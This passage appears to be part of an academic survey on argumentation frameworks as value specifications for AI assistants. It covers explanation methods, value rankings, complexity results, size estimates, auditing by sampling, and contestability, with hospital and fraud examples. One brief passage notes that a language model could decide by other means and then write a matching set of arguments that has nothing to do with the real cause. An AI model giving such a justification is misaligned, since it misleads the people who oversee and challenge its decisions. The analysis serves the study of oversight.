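A conversation can also end in agreement when the opposite conclusion is equally defensible. In an example by Ho and Schlobach, the proponent argues that Victor is a researcher because he teaches a graduate course, which only full professors do. The opponent objects that Victor is a teaching assistant on an undergraduate course, and teaching assistants cannot be researchers. The proponent replies that Victor also teaches the undergraduate course, so he is a lecturer, and lecturers cannot be teaching assistants, and the opponent concedes.

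Ho and Schlobach point out that the opponent could have defended the claim that Victor is a teaching assistant in the same way, so the dialogue shows only that he is *possibly* a researcher. They also define dialogues for grounded and sceptical acceptance, so a system could tell the reader which kind of acceptance a dialogue has established.

### Why this and not that

People who ask for a reason often have an alternative in mind. Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, use that alternative to shorten the explanation. They list the arguments that defend the accepted conclusion and the unanswered arguments against the alternative, then keep only the arguments on both lists.

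One example is a simplified version of a Dutch police system for identifying dishonest webshops. The system concludes that a shop is dishonest for two reasons: the complaint against it cannot be retracted because the police know the owner, and its web address is no longer registered with the chamber of commerce. If someone asks why the system did not apply the exception for retracted complaints, the answer includes only the first reason.

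In the hospital example, how much shorter the explanation gets depends on the question. If the son asks why the agent told his sister instead of treating the patient as incapable, the answer is only the doctor's finding, a. If he asks why the agent did not respect the request for privacy, the answer is {a, c}, which is the same length as the ordinary explanation.

The short answer {a} does not justify telling the daughter, because it does not address the privacy request. The son would have to ask about that request separately, and he might not know it exists.

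If the reader names no alternative, Borg and Bex suggest using all the arguments that directly attack the conclusion. In the webshop example, the explanation then includes both reasons again. If the two lists have nothing in common, the method returns both in full, and the result can be longer than an ordinary explanation.

The lists are easy to compare but may be hard to produce. Under preferred semantics, the list against the alternative can combine arguments from every extension that excludes it, so a program that followed the definition literally might have to go through thousands of extensions.

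### What would have changed the verdict

A diagnosis changes the framework until the verdict changes. In *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2024) instead keep the framework fixed and look for another labelling. A counterfactual is the labelling that gives the queried argument a different status while changing as few labels as possible.

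In their example, a chef serves fish or meat with white or red wine, but never white wine with meat. A customer who is offered meat and red wine turns out to be vegetarian. The closest alternative is fish and red wine, which changes two labels, while fish and white wine would change all four.

They also define semifactuals, which keep the verdict and change as many labels as possible. These give "even if" explanations. In the example with two doctors, the labelling based on {a, c, e} has a semifactual based on {b, e, f}. The agent could tell the son that his sister would get the result even if the second doctor were right. He would then know that the decision does not depend on which doctor is right, but not why.

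The complexity of finding and checking counterfactuals depends on the semantics, and semifactuals have the same complexity.

| Question | Complete or stable | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Does a labelling with a different verdict exist within k changes? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a given labelling the closest one? | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

As with smallest explanations, much of the difficulty lies in proving that nothing closer exists.

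The number of changed labels can be misleading because it includes the consequences of a disagreement. The two preferred labellings in the hospital example differ in four labels, but all four follow from which doctor is right. If a hundred other arguments depended on the same finding, the labellings would seem much further apart, although the disagreement would still be about one fact.

A framework may also have no alternative labelling. With one doctor, the hospital framework has only one complete labelling, so the method finds no counterfactual. Liu and colleagues criticise the method for this and propose another, based on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality.

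Liu and colleagues treat a framework as a set of equations that determine each argument's label from its attackers' labels. To test whether an argument is a cause, they change its label and recompute the others. They can also hold some of the others at their actual labels.

Forcing the doctor's finding, a, to be rejected has the same effect as removing it, so the daughter still gets the result. But if we force a to be undecided, meaning the finding is in dispute, then b, c, d and e all become undecided too, and she can't get the result. The finding therefore counts as a cause of e, which a simpler test that only switches arguments between accepted and rejected would miss.

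Holding other labels fixed can identify a cause that would seem irrelevant because there is a backup. Suppose a main reply defeats the only objection to a conclusion and also keeps a backup reply from being accepted. If we reject the main reply, the backup is accepted and defeats the objection instead, so the conclusion still stands and the main reply seems irrelevant. If we also keep the backup rejected, as it actually was, the conclusion fails, so the main reply counts as a cause.

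The method also handles the earlier case of two independent replies, neither of which is necessary: the two together count as a cause.

A reader who hears only that the main reply caused the verdict might expect that removing the reply would reverse the verdict. To prevent this, the explanation would also have to mention the backup, making it longer. Liu and colleagues leave analysing the complexity of their method to future work. If the framework has no cycles, a program can recompute the labels quickly, but the number of ways to choose which arguments to change and which to hold fixed grows exponentially.

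### Numbers instead of arguments

In the examples in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, which use frameworks with numerical strengths and support, an argument's final strength is its initial strength plus the final strengths of its supporters, minus those of its attackers.

One example is a decision to buy or sell a commodity. Buying starts with a strength of 1 and selling with 5. A market condition of strength 1 supports buying and attacks selling, which changes their strengths to 2 and 4. A new argument of strength 3 then attacks selling and reduces it to 1, so buying now ranks higher. The explanation can leave out any other changes made at the same time if the new argument alone is enough to reverse the ranking.

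Strengths are easy to compute when there are no cycles, because a program can start with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and work forward, using each attack and support once. If there are cycles, the program has to update the strengths repeatedly, and they may never settle. For example, under the simple rule, two arguments that start at 1 and attack each other both drop to 0, return to 1, and keep alternating.

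A system could shorten an explanation by showing only the arguments that most influence the conclusion, measured by how much the conclusion's strength changes when each one is removed. If all five hospital arguments start at 1, the rule gives a, c and e a final strength of 1, and b and d a final strength of 0. Removing c raises d to 1 and lowers e to 0. Removing any of a, b or d leaves e at 1.

The system would therefore show only the patient's consent. The doctor's finding has no influence because its effects cancel out. Without the finding, the claim of incapacity weakens the consent and the privacy request by the same amount. Even halving the finding's strength leaves e at 1, although under grounded semantics a dispute about the finding is enough to block e.

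A final strength also doesn't show how much opposition an argument faced. Selling starts at 5, loses 4 and ends at 1, while an argument that nobody questioned could start and end at 1. A reader would need the initial strengths and the attacks to tell the two apart. Whoever writes a value specification would also have to choose those initial strengths, and readers might find a number harder to challenge than a stated reason.

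### Summaries written by language models

A language model could turn any of these explanations into ordinary prose that needs no diagram. For the son, it might write, "Your parent agreed to this after asking for privacy, and a doctor had found them able to decide."

A slightly different sentence, "A doctor agreed that your sister should know," would be just as easy to read but would give the wrong reason, because the framework contains no such argument. If the son complained that the doctor had no right to decide, he would be challenging a reason the agent never used.

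Software can catch some of these errors. If the model labels each statement with the argument it expresses, a program can check in polynomial time whether the accepted arguments form an admissible set. A summary that used only c and e would fail, because neither counters the claim that the patient lacks capacity. A summary that used a, c and e would pass, even if the sentence labelled "a" misstated what the doctor found.

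One way to catch that kind of error would be to give the summary to someone who has not seen the framework, ask them to write down the arguments and attacks, and compare their version with the original. The test should include attacks whose direction matters, since a summary can describe every argument correctly and still reverse which one defeats the other.

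## How many arguments a value specification would need

The hospital's framework has had only five or six arguments so far, and none includes a value. A value specification would also have to record which value each argument serves, such as privacy or health, and which value matters more when two conflict. It would have to do this for many kinds of request, not just one about a test result.

### Letting a ranking of values decide

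*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) introduced the value-based frameworks used in the insulin experiments. In these frameworks, an attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Deleting the failed attacks leaves an ordinary framework, to which the usual semantics apply.

Facts need separate treatment, because nobody should be able to dismiss a fact by preferring another value. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience ranks first.

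The five arguments in the hospital example could have these values:

- a, the doctor's finding, and b, the claim of incapacity: fact
- c, the patient's consent: autonomy
- d, the request for privacy: privacy
- e, telling the daughter: family support

The doctor's finding defeats the claim of incapacity under every ranking, because both are about facts. Only two other attacks matter. The attack from c on d fails if privacy ranks above autonomy, and the attack from d on e fails if family support ranks above privacy. These three values can be ranked in six ways.

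| Ranking | Does the daughter get the result? | Shortest set that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Family support above privacy (three rankings) | Yes | {e} |
| Autonomy, then privacy, then family support | Yes | {a, c, e} |
| Privacy first (two rankings) | No | {a, d}, which attacks e |

In the first row, the explanation is a single argument because the ranking removes the only objection. The son would still need to know that the hospital ranks family support above privacy, and he may well want to dispute that ranking.

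The choice of labels can matter as much as the ranking. It seems odd that a request for privacy could still stand after the patient later consents, and this happens only because consent is labelled as a matter of autonomy. Labelling it as a fact would make it defeat the privacy request under all six rankings, so the daughter would always get the result.

A ranking of values cannot settle every conflict. Adding the second doctor's finding, f, to the framework leaves two preferred extensions, because a and f are both facts and attack each other. If privacy ranks first, the daughter gets the result only if the second doctor is right.

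Bench-Capon regards a cycle of attacks among arguments that promote the same value as a sign of flawed reasoning, except where facts are disputed. That seems too strict for a hospital. If two patients need the last free bed, the arguments for the two patients both promote health and attack each other, so no ranking of values can determine who gets it.

Another simplification is that each argument promotes exactly one value. *Preference-based argumentation* generalises the model to arguments that promote several values, which is closer to how people read arguments in the experiments described earlier.

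### Verdicts that hold for every ranking

If every cycle of attacks involves at least two values, the verdicts under a given ranking of the values are easy to compute. Somewhere in each cycle, an argument attacks one with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle, so the remaining framework has one preferred extension. Dunne and Bench-Capon note in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems* that the number of steps to find it grows in proportion to the number of arguments and attacks.

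An agent that acts on a fixed ranking therefore has an easy task. But the people affected may rank the values differently and may want to know whether a decision depends on the ranking. Researchers call an argument subjectively acceptable if it is accepted under at least one ranking, and objectively acceptable if it is accepted under all rankings. In the hospital example, a and c are objectively acceptable, d and e are only subjectively acceptable, and b is not accepted under any ranking.

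Ten values have 10! = 3,628,800 strict rankings. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) calls checking that many impractical, although at one millisecond per ranking it would take only about an hour. With 15 values it would take 41 years.

Probably no method is fast on every framework. Dunne and Bench-Capon prove that subjective acceptance is NP-complete and objective acceptance is coNP-complete. Their proof turns a formula into a framework where choosing a ranking amounts to choosing truth values. Each variable gets two values, "positive" and "negative", and four arguments, p, q, r and s, which attack one another in a ring. The arguments p and r promote the positive value, while q and s promote the negative one.

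If positive ranks above negative, the attacks from q on r and from s on p fail, so p and r stand. With the opposite ranking, q and s stand. p attacks every clause that contains x, and q attacks every clause that contains not-x. As in the earlier translation, the clause arguments attack φ, which stands only if each of them is defeated. A ranking under which φ stands therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The formula (x or y) and (not-x or y) becomes a framework with 11 arguments and five values, including one shared by φ and the clauses.

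A reviewer might also ask whether a verdict depends on how two values are ranked against each other. Dunne and Bench-Capon call a pair of values critical for an argument if the argument is accepted under some ranking that places the first value above the second, but under no ranking that reverses them. Privacy over autonomy is critical for the privacy request, d. No pair is critical for e, because whichever way any two values are ordered, the daughter still gets the result under some ranking. Deciding whether a pair is critical is DP-complete.

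Restricting the shape of a framework helps less when its arguments have values. Kim and colleagues show that both acceptance problems stay hard even if at most two arguments share a value. They find a fast method for frameworks that have low treewidth after adding a link between every two arguments with the same value. But if 500 arguments promote privacy, those links alone give a treewidth of at least 499, so the method is unlikely to help with a large specification.

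Bench-Capon expects the difficulty to matter little in practice, because many disputes involve only two values. That may be true of a single dispute, but a specification for a hospital would probably need more than two values.

### Building arguments from rules

In the hospital example, somebody wrote each argument by hand. In structured argumentation, people write premises and rules, and a program combines them into arguments, so the number of arguments can be very different from the number of premises and rules.

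*Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog* (Diller, Gaggl and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in ASPIC+, one of the main systems of this kind. The input contains facts, which cannot be attacked, assumptions, which can be, strict rules, which always hold, and defeasible rules, which can have exceptions. Each fact or assumption is an argument on its own. When there is an argument for every premise of a rule, the program combines those arguments with the rule to make a larger one. One argument can attack another by contradicting an assumption it uses, contradicting the conclusion of a defeasible rule it uses, or denying that such a rule applies.

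Suppose a patient can go home after passing ten checks, on matters such as medication and transport. Each check can be passed on a nurse's record or a doctor's record, with a separate rule for each. A final rule allows the patient to go home after passing all ten checks, for a total of 21 rules. If both records exist for every check, there are also 20 assumptions, one for each record, that the record is correct.

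Each argument for sending the patient home uses one of the two records for each check. With 10 checks, there are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to choose the records, so the program builds 1,024 arguments for sending the patient home. Adding the 20 records and the 20 arguments for individual checks gives 1,064 arguments in total. With 20 checks, there would be 41 rules and more than a million arguments for sending the patient home.

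The attacks multiply too. If somebody shows that the nurse's record on medication is wrong, that one objection attacks the record, the argument for the medication check that uses it, and half of the 1,024 larger arguments, for a total of 514 attacks. The patient can still go home, because the other 512 arguments use the doctor's record.

Lehtonen, Rapberger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Argumentation Frameworks Induced by Assumption-based Argumentation* that the number of arguments can even be infinite. Suppose one rule infers "the patient can consent" from "the patient understands the treatment", and another makes the reverse inference. A program could apply these two rules in turn any number of times and get a new argument each time. To prevent this, it can keep just one argument for each combination of assumptions and conclusion. That makes the framework finite but doesn't reduce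 the number of arguments for the checklist, because all 1,024 use different sets of records.

Rules with variables cause growth at an earlier stage. A rule such as "if X is a close relative of Y and Y consents, X may see Y's results" stands for one rule per pair of people. With 1,000 people, that is a million rules, nearly all of them about pairs who are not close relatives. Diller and colleagues avoid most of these rules by first computing which premises can be derived, then creating only the rules that use them.

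Their program can also leave out arguments that are certain to fail, which reduces one of their examples from eight arguments to five. This is sensible for computing verdicts, but a person may ask about the omitted arguments. For example, if a patient's request was rejected outright, the reduced framework would not include it.

### Reasoning without building every argument

A program does not have to construct every argument, because it can work with the rules and premises directly. It can determine that the patient passed each of the ten checks and then apply the final rule, without listing the 1,024 combinations. Exponential growth would be a serious objection to value specifications if the program had to construct every argument.

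Lehtonen and colleagues show that a small framework is also enough. For every intermediate conclusion, such as "the patient passed the medication check", they add two assumptions, that it can be derived and that it cannot. The final rule can then refer to the first assumption, so the program doesn't have to combine the rule with every possible derivation. If nobody disputes the records, this gives 63 arguments for the checklist instead of 1,064.

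The translation also changes what counts as a short explanation. In the original framework, any one of the 1,024 arguments is a complete explanation, although it contains ten records and eleven rules. In the smaller framework, the explanation needs 11 arguments, one for each check and one for the conclusion. Both explanations contain the same reasoning, so comparing explanation sizes across frameworks built differently would be misleading.

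Lehtonen and colleagues tested their translation on 2,400 randomly generated rule bases without circular rules, each with 1,000 to 5,000 atomic statements. Combined with an ordinary framework solver, the translation solved 2,371 of them within ten minutes each. An older program that also translates rules into a framework, but without this safeguard on size, solved 195. ASPforABA, which works directly on the rules, was faster on many of the easier cases but ran out of time more often under complete semantics. However, Apostolakis and colleagues report that ASPforABA came first in all six tasks of the 2025 competition track for assumption-based argumentation.

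*Instantiations and Computational Aspects of Non-Flat Assumption-based Argumentation* (2024) points out that a program that needs to know only which assumptions stand can also skip arguments that only establish an intermediate step. In the checklist, nothing depends on attacks from the 1,044 arguments that use rules, so the program could drop them all. The remaining 20 records would be enough to compute the answer but not to explain it.

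Explanations can also stay small. Ulbricht and Wallner (2022) prove in *Strongly Accepting Subframeworks* that every acceptable argument has a strong explanation with no more arguments than the framework has distinct conclusions. The checklist has 31 distinct conclusions, counting each record as one, so the limit is 31 arguments out of 1,064 in the full framework.

The proof starts with any admissible set that contains the argument. If two members have the same conclusion, they attack the same arguments, so one is enough for the defence and the other can be removed. Repeating this leaves at most one argument per conclusion.

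The proof requires that attacks depend only on the attacker's conclusion. Preferences or values can break this condition. Suppose two arguments conclude that the agent should keep a result secret, one to protect privacy and the other to protect health. Under some rankings of these values, only one of the arguments defeats a given opposing argument. A program can fix this by keeping one argument for each combination of conclusion and value. With ten values, the limit for the checklist rises from 31 to 310, still far below an exponential number.

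Ulbricht and Wallner also show that explaining a verdict through rules can require less material than explaining it through arguments. In an example adapted from theirs, the agent assumes that a consent form is valid and infers that it may share a result. Someone objects that the form is two years old and that forms lapse after one year. The reply is that a form that old predates the rule on lapsing, so the rule does not apply to it.

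An explanation made of arguments must include the reply, because someone could otherwise add back only the objection. An explanation made of rules can leave out the form's age and keep only the assumption that the form is valid, the rule about sharing results, and the rule that exempts old forms. Anyone who raises the objection has to add the form's age, which also makes the reply available. Using rules therefore removes some of the unrealistic combinations that made strong explanations longer and harder to check.

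### Sizes of published examples

Published examples with values are very small. Bench-Capon's main one is a dispute over insulin between Hal, a diabetic, and Carla, who owns the insulin. It begins with three arguments about life and property and grows to eight as objections and facts are added. Dunne and Bench-Capon use a version with four arguments. Kim and colleagues illustrate their definitions with six arguments about a city development, which promote sustainability, economics or traffic.

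Rule-based examples are not much larger. Ho and Schlobach derive their dialogue about whether Victor is a researcher from five facts, six rules and two constraints.

| Example | Size |
|---|---|
| Hal and Carla, Dunne and Bench-Capon | 4 arguments, 2 values |
| City development, Kim and colleagues | 6 arguments, 3 values |
| Hal and Carla, Bench-Capon | 8 arguments, 2 values and fact |
| Victor's job, Ho and Schlobach | 5 facts, 6 rules, 2 constraints |
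| Online trade fraud, simplified, Borg and Bex | 20 arguments |
| Random rule bases, Lehtonen and colleagues | 1,000 to 5,000 atomic statements |

The fraud example comes closest to a system in practical use. According to *Argumentation-driven Information Extraction* (2018), the Dutch police receive around 40,000 reports of online trade fraud a year, but the relevant law consists of a single article of the criminal code and a fairly small set of precedents. A small set of arguments can cover many cases if the cases are alike. A hospital or household would involve fewer decisions, but about many more subjects.

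Benchmarks based on practice are rare, and Diller and colleagues note a lack of rule-based ones derived from real problems. Odekerken's generator helps fill this gap. ICCMA's *Benchmarks* lists it among the sources for the 2025 competition, where it supplied 120 of the 320 instances in the assumption-based track. Odekerken originally designed it for different reasoning tasks, which may be partly why the competition's questions about its instances were easy. Apostolakis and colleagues do not give the sizes of the instances.

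Large online debate maps may not be a good guide to how many arguments a value specification would need. Contributors can keep adding points to a popular debate, including repetitions, and nobody has to make the result precise enough for an agent to act on. Graphs generated by language models have a similar problem. A model can produce thousands of arguments about almost anything, so the size of its graph depends partly on how long someone ran it.

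### An estimate for a domestic or medical assistant

There is no real specification to measure, so the best available option is to estimate the number of arguments from a specification's parts. The estimate below starts with types of situation, such as "a relative asks for a test result" or "a patient refuses medication". In each type, a few values are at stake, and each value contributes one argument for or against an action. Each argument has some exceptions, and each exception may have replies. The numbers in the first four rows are assumptions.

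| | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of situation | 50 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Values at stake in each type | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Exceptions to each value's argument | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Replies to each exception | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Arguments per type of situation | 6 | 33 | 155 |
| Arguments in total | 300 | 9,900 | 310,000 |

In the middle column, each type of situation has three arguments from values, 15 exceptions and 15 replies. The small column might suit a domestic assistant that handles visitors, calls and reminders. The middle column is a guess at what a medical assistant with a limited role would need, and the large column is a guess for an assistant that works throughout a hospital. At 20 words per argument, the small, middle and large specifications would have about 6,000, 200,000 and 6 million words.

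The fraud example gives a rough check on the middle column. In its simplified form, that narrow legal question needs 20 arguments. If each of 300 types of situation needed the same number, the total would be 6,000. This is the same order of magnitude as 9,900, although one simplified example is weak support.

The totals assume that different types of situation share no arguments, probably the least realistic assumption. Incapacity, consent and emergencies would come up in many of them. If the middle specification took all its exceptions from a common list of 200, each with one reply, it would need 900 arguments from values and 400 for the exceptions and replies, or 1,300 in total. The total may therefore depend more on how far authors can reuse exceptions than on whether a hospital has 300 types of situation or 600.

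Alternative derivations increase the number of arguments. Suppose each of the 9,900 arguments depends on three conditions, and the specification includes two ways to establish each condition. A program that built every argument would then produce eight versions of each, or 79,200 in total. If the arguments share 500 distinct conditions, people would have to write only about 10,900 rules, one for each original argument and two for each condition. For structured argumentation, the number of rules is therefore a better measure of how much people have to write and read.

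The ranking could also be large. A single ranking of ten values settles all 45 comparisons between pairs of values. But a hospital might put privacy above family support when a relative asks for a test result, and reverse the order when the patient is missing. If the ranking can differ between situations, each type in the middle column needs its own order for three values, for a total of 900 comparisons.

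One decision would involve far fewer arguments than the whole specification. In the middle column, a request that falls under one type of situation involves 33 arguments, and one that falls under three types involves at most 99. This assumes that the situations are classified well and that a dispute about one type rarely depends on arguments from another.

The published examples with values are far smaller than these estimates. The largest has eight arguments, while the small specification would have 300 and the middle one more than 8,000. Most of the examples were written to illustrate a definition or a proof, which takes only a handful of arguments. Competition frameworks do reach the estimated sizes, but they weren't written to describe an agent's values.

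## Whether short explanations make a large specification open to checking and challenge

A specification with 9,900 arguments, the middle estimate for a medical assistant, is far more than most people would read. Supporters can reply that nobody needs to read it all, because people can read the reasons for individual decisions. That reply rests on four premises:

1. Every decision has an explanation.
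2. The explanation is short.
3. A reader can verify it.
4. Reading such explanations gives people a grasp of the specification as a whole.

Someone could grant everything about individual decisions and still doubt that they add up to a grasp of the whole.

### Whether a decision has a short explanation that people can verify

Every verdict has a formal explanation. An accepted argument belongs to an admissible set, and a rejected argument has a rejecting subframework, which may be the whole framework. But such an explanation accounts for the agent's decision only if the agent acts on the framework. If a language model decides in some other way and then writes a matching set of arguments, the justification it gives people may have nothing to do with the cause of the decision.

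*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system designed to avoid this problem. ArgEval recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model first reads clinical guidelines and builds a general framework for each treatment. Each argument has a numerical strength and a condition, such as the patient's age. For a particular patient, the model extracts the relevant facts, and a program removes the arguments whose conditions the patient does not meet. A fixed formula then calculates a score from the remaining arguments, so those arguments determine the recommendation.

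Even so, the explanation can fail to show the source of an error. ArgEval wrongly favoured surgery for a patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The general framework covered the reasons against surgery, but the language model had failed to apply them to this patient. To catch the error, a reader who agreed with every argument in the explanation would have had to notice that one was missing. A hospital's agent would face the same difficulty in deciding whether a scribbled note counts as consent.

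Nobody has measured the length of explanations in a real value specification, but authors can control it. Before releasing a specification, they could run it on thousands of invented requests and rewrite any part whose smallest explanations exceed, say, 15 arguments. ArgEval has a stricter limit, allowing no argument more than two steps from the recommendation, partly to spare users mental effort. The five arguments in the hospital example would break that limit, because the longest chain from the doctor's finding to the decision has four attacks. Authors who adopted the limit would have to leave out some replies or merge them into longer arguments.

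Students working alone missed more than a third of the attacks in small frameworks. Software can instead check that an admissible set answers every attack on its members, so the reader only has to judge whether the arguments are true and the attacks are fair. This division of labour is sensible, but which arguments and attacks the reader gets to judge depends on the explanation the software shows.

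### A million equally small explanations

Suppose a framework has 61 arguments: an argument x, its 20 attackers, and 40 unattacked arguments, two against each attacker. An explanation of x needs one argument against each attacker, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 smallest explanations, each with 21 arguments including x.

Suppose x is a decision to move a patient to another hospital. For each objection, one answer appeals to the patient's welfare and the other to the hospital's budget. The hospital could always show the explanation that mentions only welfare. Its arguments all stand, and they are enough to defend the move. But the reader would get a misleading picture of the specification, because the explanation leaves out the budget arguments, which also stand and might be the only answer to an objection in another case.

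One remedy is to show what all the explanations share. Here that is only x itself, because neither answer to any objection is necessary.

A fixed selection rule, such as taking the first answer in alphabetical order, stops the hospital from choosing case by case. But the people who write the arguments would know the rule and could choose names to suit it. Random selection is harder to exploit. If a program tosses a coin for each objection, the chance of showing only welfare answers is one in 1,048,576. The hospital would have to commit to the draw in advance, because otherwise staff could repeat it until they liked the result.

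The program could also show two explanations that overlap as little as possible, which in this example would cover all 40 answers. Or it could list the 20 objections with both answers beside each, which is longer but leaves nothing out. Such a list works only if the choices are independent. In the discharge example, where the daughter could either stay with the patient or fetch the medicine, a list would wrongly suggest that she could do both.

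Perhaps the best remedy is to let a critic choose which defence to examine. A patient's representative could ask for the one that relies least on welfare, and so see the reasons that the hospital would prefer not to publicise.

### What a sample of decisions can show

An auditor can know why an agent made one decision without knowing what it would do in other cases. The auditor might try to find out by reading the reasons for a random sample of decisions.

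Suppose the auditor reads 300 explanations and finds no fault. If a proportion p of all decisions were faulty, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%.

For an agent that makes 100,000 decisions a year, that still allows for almost 1,000 faulty ones. The audit also reveals very little about rare cases. If a serious kind of case makes up one decision in 10,000, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. The agent could get every such case wrong, and the audit would probably not detect it. To bound the fault rate at one in 10,000, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 decisions and find no faults. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours instead of 25.

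These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every fault. An auditor who notices 70% of them can bound the fault rate at about 1.4% rather than 1%.

Auditors can do better by sampling serious cases separately. If they checked 300 decisions about withdrawing treatment and found no faults, they could bound the fault rate for those decisions at 1%. But somebody has to know in advance which cases are serious, and if such cases are rare, the auditors may have to invent most of them. Checking 300 decisions for each of the 300 types of situation in the middle estimate would take 90,000 decisions.

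The best reply is that reasons carry more information than verdicts. An auditor may spot a bad argument even when the verdict is right, and correcting it can improve other decisions that use it. Dejl and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They tested ArgEval on 360 invented patients and nine treatments, for a total of 3,240 recommendations. They then chose one patient for whom ArgEval had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. They adjusted the strengths of the arguments for one treatment and, for the other, surgery, clarified the descriptions of two facts that the language model had to extract.

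Those changes, which came from studying a single case, raised the share of recommendations that matched the labels from 80.1% to 87.8% across all patients, or about 250 more matches. The labels came from rules reviewed by an oncologist. The changes also brought ArgEval level with the same language model answering directly, without a framework.

The result may not carry over to a broad specification. The 360 patients were all the combinations of five characteristics, so a lesson from one was likely to apply to many others. A hospital's rules about visitors and medication have much less in common. If 300 explanations contained ten arguments each, they would cover at most 3,000 of the 9,900 arguments, and fewer if some arguments recurred. Dejl and colleagues also had labels to show that their changes helped, but a disputed question of values may have no agreed answers to compare with.

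### Overturning a verdict

An explanation lists the arguments behind a decision, but it does not always show which of them a challenger should attack. In the hospital example, the son can reverse the decision by disproving the consent, but not by disproving the doctor's finding.

In the example with 20 objections to moving a patient, each objection has two answers, so defeating one answer does not change the conclusion. A challenger has to defeat both answers to the same objection, but a smallest explanation includes only one of them.

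Raising a new objection can be easier. A single new argument that attacks x is always enough to defeat it if nothing attacks the new argument. The computation is then trivial, and the dispute is over whether the people who maintain the specification should admit the argument and whether they have an answer to it. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent recommends a drug because it treats the patient's condition effectively. When a physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, the program recomputes the verdicts and may now advise against the drug.

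The same recomputation can change verdicts that the challenger never looked at. In a chain of 1,000 arguments, where each is attacked only by the one before it, the first argument is accepted, the second is rejected, and the verdicts continue to alternate. If a new argument defeats the first one, all 1,000 verdicts are reversed.

A real specification would probably be less fragile, but shared arguments create the same risk. In the version of the middle estimate with a common list of 200 exceptions, each exception attacks an average of 22.5 arguments from values. Someone who defeats an exception to win one case also removes that objection to every other argument it attacks. Sharing exceptions makes the specification shorter and easier to read, but each change affects more arguments.

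### Changing one verdict while keeping others

Enforcement is the task of changing a framework to obtain chosen verdicts. In *Optimal Status Enforcement in Abstract Argumentation*, Niskanen, Wallner and Järvisalo look for the framework closest to the original that accepts some given arguments and rejects others. Enforcement can add attacks as well as remove them, whereas a diagnosis only removes things. The table gives results for admissible sets from *Pakota* (Niskanen, 2016), where the aim is always to change as few attacks as possible.

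| Goal | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Make a given set admissible | in P |
| Make a given set part of an admissible set | NP-complete |
| Make given arguments credulously accepted | NP-complete |
| Make given arguments credulously accepted and others rejected | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Rejections make the problem harder because the program has to confirm that no admissible set contains the rejected arguments. Niskanen, Wallner and Järvisalo note in *Extension Enforcement under Grounded Semantics in Abstract Argumentation* that such problems can be NP-hard even under grounded semantics, although acceptance itself is easy to decide there.

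The last row of the table is close to what a careful maintainer would want, which is to correct one verdict and keep the 300 that an auditor has already approved. Finding the smallest such change may be infeasible, but testing a proposed change is much easier, since a program can rerun the 300 decisions and list any that differ. Like the regression tests that programmers run after editing software, this test doesn't cover cases outside those 300.

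The smallest change may also be unreasonable. Deleting the consent's attack on the privacy request takes one edit, but someone still has to explain why consent should not cancel an earlier request.

People may also want to know whether further information could change a verdict on an argument. If someone can list the arguments that might still come up, this is the same problem as verifying a strong explanation. The arguments known so far form the proposed explanation, and the verdict is stable if it holds whichever of the listed arguments are added. For admissible sets, deciding whether the verdict is stable is Π₂ᵖ-complete if the argument is accepted. If it is rejected, the problem is to verify a rejecting subframework, which is coNP-complete.

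In the hospital example, the consent and the decision to tell the daughter already form a strong explanation, so an agent that knew only those two arguments would not have to wait for the doctor. But this assurance covers only the listed arguments. If the patient withdraws consent tomorrow and nobody has listed that possibility, the verdict could change.

### What advocates of contestable AI have shown

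Contestable AI systems make decisions that people can dispute and have corrected. European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) calls argumentation "ideally suited" to this because it can supply explanations, handle objections and revise the reasoning afterwards.

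Leofante and colleagues give the example of a bank that grants loans only to applicants in continuous employment and treats any career break as an interruption. An applicant who took parental leave can object to how the bank applied the rule in their case. A regulator can object to the rule itself, without referring to any applicant. Leofante and colleagues argue that explanations of individual decisions are enough for the applicant, but the regulator needs an explanation of the whole system. So even strong advocates of argumentation do not claim that explaining decisions one at a time opens the whole specification to challenge. Their position paper leaves providing evidence and building solvers for large frameworks to future work.

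In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) describe a system in which a language model generates arguments for and against a claim and gives each one a strength. A formula then uses these to compute the strength of the claim. They prove that strengthening an argument for the claim never weakens the claim, and that strengthening an argument against it never strengthens the claim.

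This guarantee is useful but modest. A challenge cannot backfire, but it may have too little effect to reverse the verdict, and under the main formula it may have none. Freedman and colleagues also suggest that people could oversee frameworks with very many arguments by checking only the most significant ones, but their experiments used frameworks of three or seven arguments, including the claim.

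Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, start from the result a user wants. In their example, a user thinks a film deserves a score of 0.3 instead of 0.827. Their program repeatedly adjusts the weights of the attacks and supports until the score is close enough to the target. It succeeded on every randomly generated framework, including those with 100 arguments, which took under 1.5 seconds on average.

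That shows how easily a complaint can change a system's output, but a fair procedure also has to reject bad complaints. The program would work just as well for a user with no good reason for the lower score. It can also adjust many weights at once, which may change other decisions that use the same weights.

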